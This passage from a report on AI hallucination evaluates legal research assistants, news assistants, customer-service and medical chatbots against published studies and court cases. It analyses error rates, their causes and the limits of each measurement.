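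Fan and colleagues sampled the same number of claims from each reply, where there were enough, to make models with short and long replies easier to compare. This stops long replies from dominating the result, but it doesn't measure whether a reply left out something important. The judge also extracts only cited claims, so a model could lower its rate by citing sources only for its safest claims, although the instructions require citations for doubtful ones too. A developer who uses this kind of judge should also count uncited factual claims.

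### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions to find out when models guess. Some were about things that don't exist, such as how tall "Mount Everbriar" is or who wrote a made-up paper. Others were about real but obscure works, including papers with fewer than 50 citations and art from local galleries. The art and research questions had the same wording for real and made-up works, so they differed only in whether the work existed.

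The models declined more often when the work was invented and hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues attribute this to training data containing traces of obscure papers but none of invented ones. These traces make a paper seem familiar without supplying its details, and a guess has some chance of being right. GPT-5.2-thinking declined considerably more often than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on obscure works, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern.

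Invented names are convenient for testing because the correct response is always to decline. But a test that used only invented names would overestimate how reliably a chatbot declines questions about little-known products or minor court cases, which users are more likely to ask about.

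## Failures and results in products people use

Companies rarely disclose how their chatbots search for evidence or check replies, so outside researchers usually have to judge a product by its answers. Some of the most careful tests cover legal research tools, whose mistakes can reach a court.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, launched research assistants that retrieve documents from their legal databases. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations to nearly zero. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these products on 202 questions for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They registered the questions in advance so that the products' answers couldn't influence which ones they chose. Eighty were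 general research questions, 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

Raters with legal training scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. This standard is stricter than faithfulness to the retrieved text, because the cited source also had to be valid law for the question. An accurate summary of an overruled case, for example, counted as a hallucination. Refusals, irrelevant answers and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

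| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 19% | 50% |

The last column and the 19% hallucination rate for Ask Practical Law AI are calculated from the other figures. The product seems fairly safe at that rate because the total includes questions it didn't properly answer. It got about half of the rest wrong.

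The researchers also gave the questions to GPT-4 without retrieval. It hallucinated on 43% of them, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three products hallucinated less often, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The products may use other models, and GPT-4 was told not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages it from declining to answer. The direct answers from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) contrasts the products' rates with a rate of at least 58% for general models, but that figure comes from an earlier study with different questions.

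Westlaw's answers were also longer, at 350 words on average against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more places to go wrong. If each word of a Westlaw answer carried the same risk as a word from Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's rate would be

$$1-(1-0.17)^{350/219}\approx0.26$$

or 26%. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between 17% and 33%.

### Which step went wrong

The three products list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare the documents with the answers and look for likely causes of hallucinations. Some hallucinations had more than one likely cause.

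| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI failed most often at the search step. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. Ask Practical Law AI made a similar mistake when asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on negligence law, but the system retrieved guidance on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. Rewriting the question to stand alone wouldn't have helped, because it was already complete. The system needed to identify the legal issue before searching.

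A retrieved source can seem to match a question well and still not apply. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as current law and cited the decision that had overruled it. The error was in judging whether the evidence was sufficient, since a retriever that compares only wording can't identify which of two decisions is in force.

Westlaw's search often found useful documents, but the model then misread them. One answer claimed that the Supreme Court had established a rule in *Robers v. United States*, when the court had held the opposite. Another attributed a defendant's announced position to a court that was only describing it. Better retrieval would not have prevented either mistake.

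Westlaw's checking may also have hidden some errors. Several of the product's answers included a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product adds citations after drafting an answer and leaves out cases flagged by KeyCite, Westlaw's service for tracking whether a decision is still good law. If so, the check removed the citation but kept the claim, and lawyers lost the easiest way to discover that the claim was out of date.

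Lawyers have reported the same kind of error in ordinary use. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking the Westlaw and Lexis assistants whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer might sound reasonable and cite a real case, but the case wouldn't support the assistant's claim.

### The vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters responded that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. It suggested that the researchers had used types of questions that its customers rarely or never ask. The company had also objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching statutes and court decisions and was designed to decline questions outside its collection of practice guides.

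The second objection explains that product's many unanswered questions, but not its many wrong answers. The objection that the questions were unusual is stronger, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and acknowledge that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers see hallucinations in everyday work. A product that was right on 42% of the study's questions could be right on 90% of its customers' questions.

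LexisNexis replied that it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfect answers. That promise covers whether a linked case exists, but not whether it supports the answer. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it gave a working link to a real case that a different judge had decided.

### Later tests of legal products

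The products have changed a lot since 2024, and no published study seems to have tested the newer versions on the same 202 questions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that tests of legal AI appear slowly and that each covers particular tools and tasks at one point in time.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, the closest follow-up to the 2024 test, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) evaluated Westlaw's and LexisNexis's tools for comparing the laws of all 50 US states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. One of them also worked on the 2024 test. They also tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped develop.

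| System | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | Actual "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best earlier retrieval system | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The two commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw answered 596 times that a state had a rule when, according to the answer key, it didn't. For example, it answered that Alaska could deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits and cited sections of the law that don't allow this. Lexis+ AI missed most of the rules that existed. It also changed its answer to 12 of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

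The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled over six months, was also incomplete. Of STARA's 181 apparently false "yes" answers, 135 turned out to be right, which raised its accuracy to 92%. The team checked only a sample of the commercial tools' apparent errors and found that 5 of 47 such answers from Westlaw were right. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters of input, so it received less context than the others. The results show that legal retrieval products still made many mistakes on a hard task, but not whether hallucination rates have fallen since 2024.

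*VLAIR* (2025), a test by the benchmarking company Vals AI, found a more favourable result. Law firms contributed 200 research questions typical of private practice, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. Three specialised legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, gave accurate answers 78% to 81% of the time, and ChatGPT with web search reached 80%. The specialised products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid and relevant sources, so their databases seem to have improved citations more than accuracy. All four products did better than lawyers working without generative AI.

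Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, which may have kept weaker results out, and at least one participant is its customer. The market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the test doesn't contradict the findings about Westlaw and Lexis. It also measured the overall quality of answers, not how often they contained a hallucination.

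### Invented quotations from real cases

In April 2026, a US federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a criminal case because of two briefs he had prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer assistant. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes how a staff member uploaded documents from the trial court and had CoCounsel write a first draft, which the lawyer worked on for six hours. The judges became suspicious because the file was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

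All the cases in the brief existed, but three quotations did not appear in their sources or, as far as the judges could find, anywhere else. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld that sentence. These are content-grounding failures. A program could easily have caught the false quotations by searching the opinions for the exact words, but catching the false account of *Washington* required somebody to read the decision.

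Checking certainly failed, as the lawyer admitted. The opinion doesn't establish whether CoCounsel drafted the brief from parametric knowledge or retrieved the cited decisions first and then misused good evidence.

The law firm Steptoe reports that Thomson Reuters has since rebuilt CoCounsel so that every citation leads to a source the lawyer can open, and adds that lawyers still have to read the source.

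According to *Commit or Abstain?*, a public tracker has counted 2,203 court matters with AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. This count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. It is also weak evidence about retrieval. When the count stood at just over 400, Afane and colleagues noted that most reported cases involved consumer chatbots rather than legal research products.

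### A refund the airline didn't offer

In one of the best-known chatbot failures, the chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed Jake Moffatt in 2022 about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out refunds for trips that had already taken place. The failure may have had nothing to do with retrieval. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and ordered it to compensate him.

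The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot might have retrieved the policy page and misstated it, or a person might have written the reply years earlier and never updated it, so the case is not evidence against retrieval. It does show a failure of checking, because nothing in the system compared the false statement with the correct policy, which was one click away.

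### Sourcing and accuracy in news answers

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested four general assistants, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, on questions about the news. Journalists judged more than 3,000 replies on criteria that included accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*). The table shows the main results from the EBU (2025) and the figure for problems of any size, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also reported.

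| Problem | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem | 20% |

The last two groups add up to 51% of replies, but only 45% of replies had a significant problem, so at least 6% must be in both.

A true reply could still count as having a sourcing problem, because the category covers missing sources as well as misleading and incorrect ones. Crediting a broadcaster with a claim it never made is more serious, because the broadcaster's reputation makes the claim more credible. The accuracy problems included invented details, which suggest a failure in using the evidence, and outdated information, which suggests a problem with the source or the search.

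Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing result. According to the EBU and BBC, 72% of its replies had a significant sourcing problem, while the other three assistants were all below 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the replies, the other three averaged

$$\frac{4\times31-72}{3}\approx17$$

percent. The overall figure of 31% therefore describes none of the four assistants well.

The assistants had improved during the year. In a BBC study published in February 2025, 51% of replies to questions about BBC news had significant problems, compared with 37% in the later round. The 37% figure presumably covers only comparable replies, since the overall rate in that round was 45%.

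The broadcasters didn't compare the same assistants with and without retrieval, so neither round can show whether it helped. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from the German public broadcaster DW, reports that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. All the assistants they tested in 2025 have since received newer models.

### Faster customer service at LinkedIn

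A knowledge graph has also helped in a working product, though the measured benefit was speed. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graphs for Customer Service Question Answering* (Xu, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that LinkedIn's support staff used for about six months. The system turned each past support ticket into a small tree, with branches for parts such as the problem and its solution, and linked related tickets. When an employee asked a question, it found similar tickets, took the relevant parts from the graph and had a language model write an answer.

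LinkedIn randomly split its support team into a group that used the system and a group that worked as before. The median time to resolve an issue was five hours with the system and seven without it, a reduction of 28.6%. Because the split was random, the system probably caused the difference.

The result doesn't show how often the system's answers lacked support. Trained staff read each answer before acting on it and could ignore a bad one, so resolution times could fall even if some answers contained hallucinations. The comparison also doesn't show that the graph caused the improvement, because the other group had no retrieval assistant. Evidence for the graph comes from a separate offline test, in which the system ranked the right tickets much higher than ordinary text retrieval did.

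### Chatbots for dialysis patients

Patients are less able than support staff to recognise a bad answer. In a trial at three South Korean hospitals in late 2025, Hwang and Lee (2026) randomly assigned 45 people on dialysis to one of two chatbots or to standard care. Both chatbots used GPT-4o and retrieved from the same medical knowledge base, but one also used the patient's own clinical data. Those data could matter a great deal for advice on diet or medication, which may be right for most patients but wrong for a particular one.

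Forty-two people completed the trial, 14 in each group. After four weeks they rated how much information they still needed on a five-point scale. Patients with the personalised chatbot reported needing less information about both medication and diet than those with the general one, with average scores of 2.93 and 3.86. The difference was 0.86 standard deviations, but because the groups were small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.63.

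The personalised chatbot's advantage over standard care was smaller (0.64 standard deviations for medication and 0.54 for diet) and could have been due to chance. These figures suggest that the general chatbot did no better than standard care, and perhaps slightly worse. Many patients made little use of the chatbots. Nine of the ten who had been on dialysis for one to three years counted as engaged users, but only five of the 18 who had been on it for four years or more did.

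The trial's main outcome was whether patients felt they needed more information, not whether the chatbots' replies were supported or true. A patient who receives a confident but false answer about potassium may also stop looking for information. Before the trial, 15 clinical experts rated four models' answers to 60 questions from patients, and ChatGPT-4o scored highest for accuracy, with an average of 3.60. That test helped the researchers choose a model, but it can't replace checking what the finished chatbots told patients. Hwang and Lee estimate that a conclusive trial would need 50 to 55 people per group. In such a trial, clinicians could also compare a sample of replies with the retrieved text.

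### Products that edit with a graph

No one seems to have published an independent test of a product that uses a knowledge graph to correct its drafts. LinkedIn's system retrieves information from its graph before the model generates an answer, so its results are evidence about retrieval rather than editing. Companies may use graph-based editing without disclosing it, but outside testers couldn't then separate its effect from the effects of the search or the model.

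Among the products described here, Westlaw's suspected use of KeyCite may come closest to knowledge-graph editing. Records of how later decisions treat earlier ones form a graph, with triples such as (*People v. Lopez*, overrules, *Arturo D.*). An editor with access to this graph could find a claim that relies on an overruled case and withdraw it or replace it with the current rule. Westlaw appears to have removed only the citation, which leaves the user with the same false claim and less chance of noticing that it is false.
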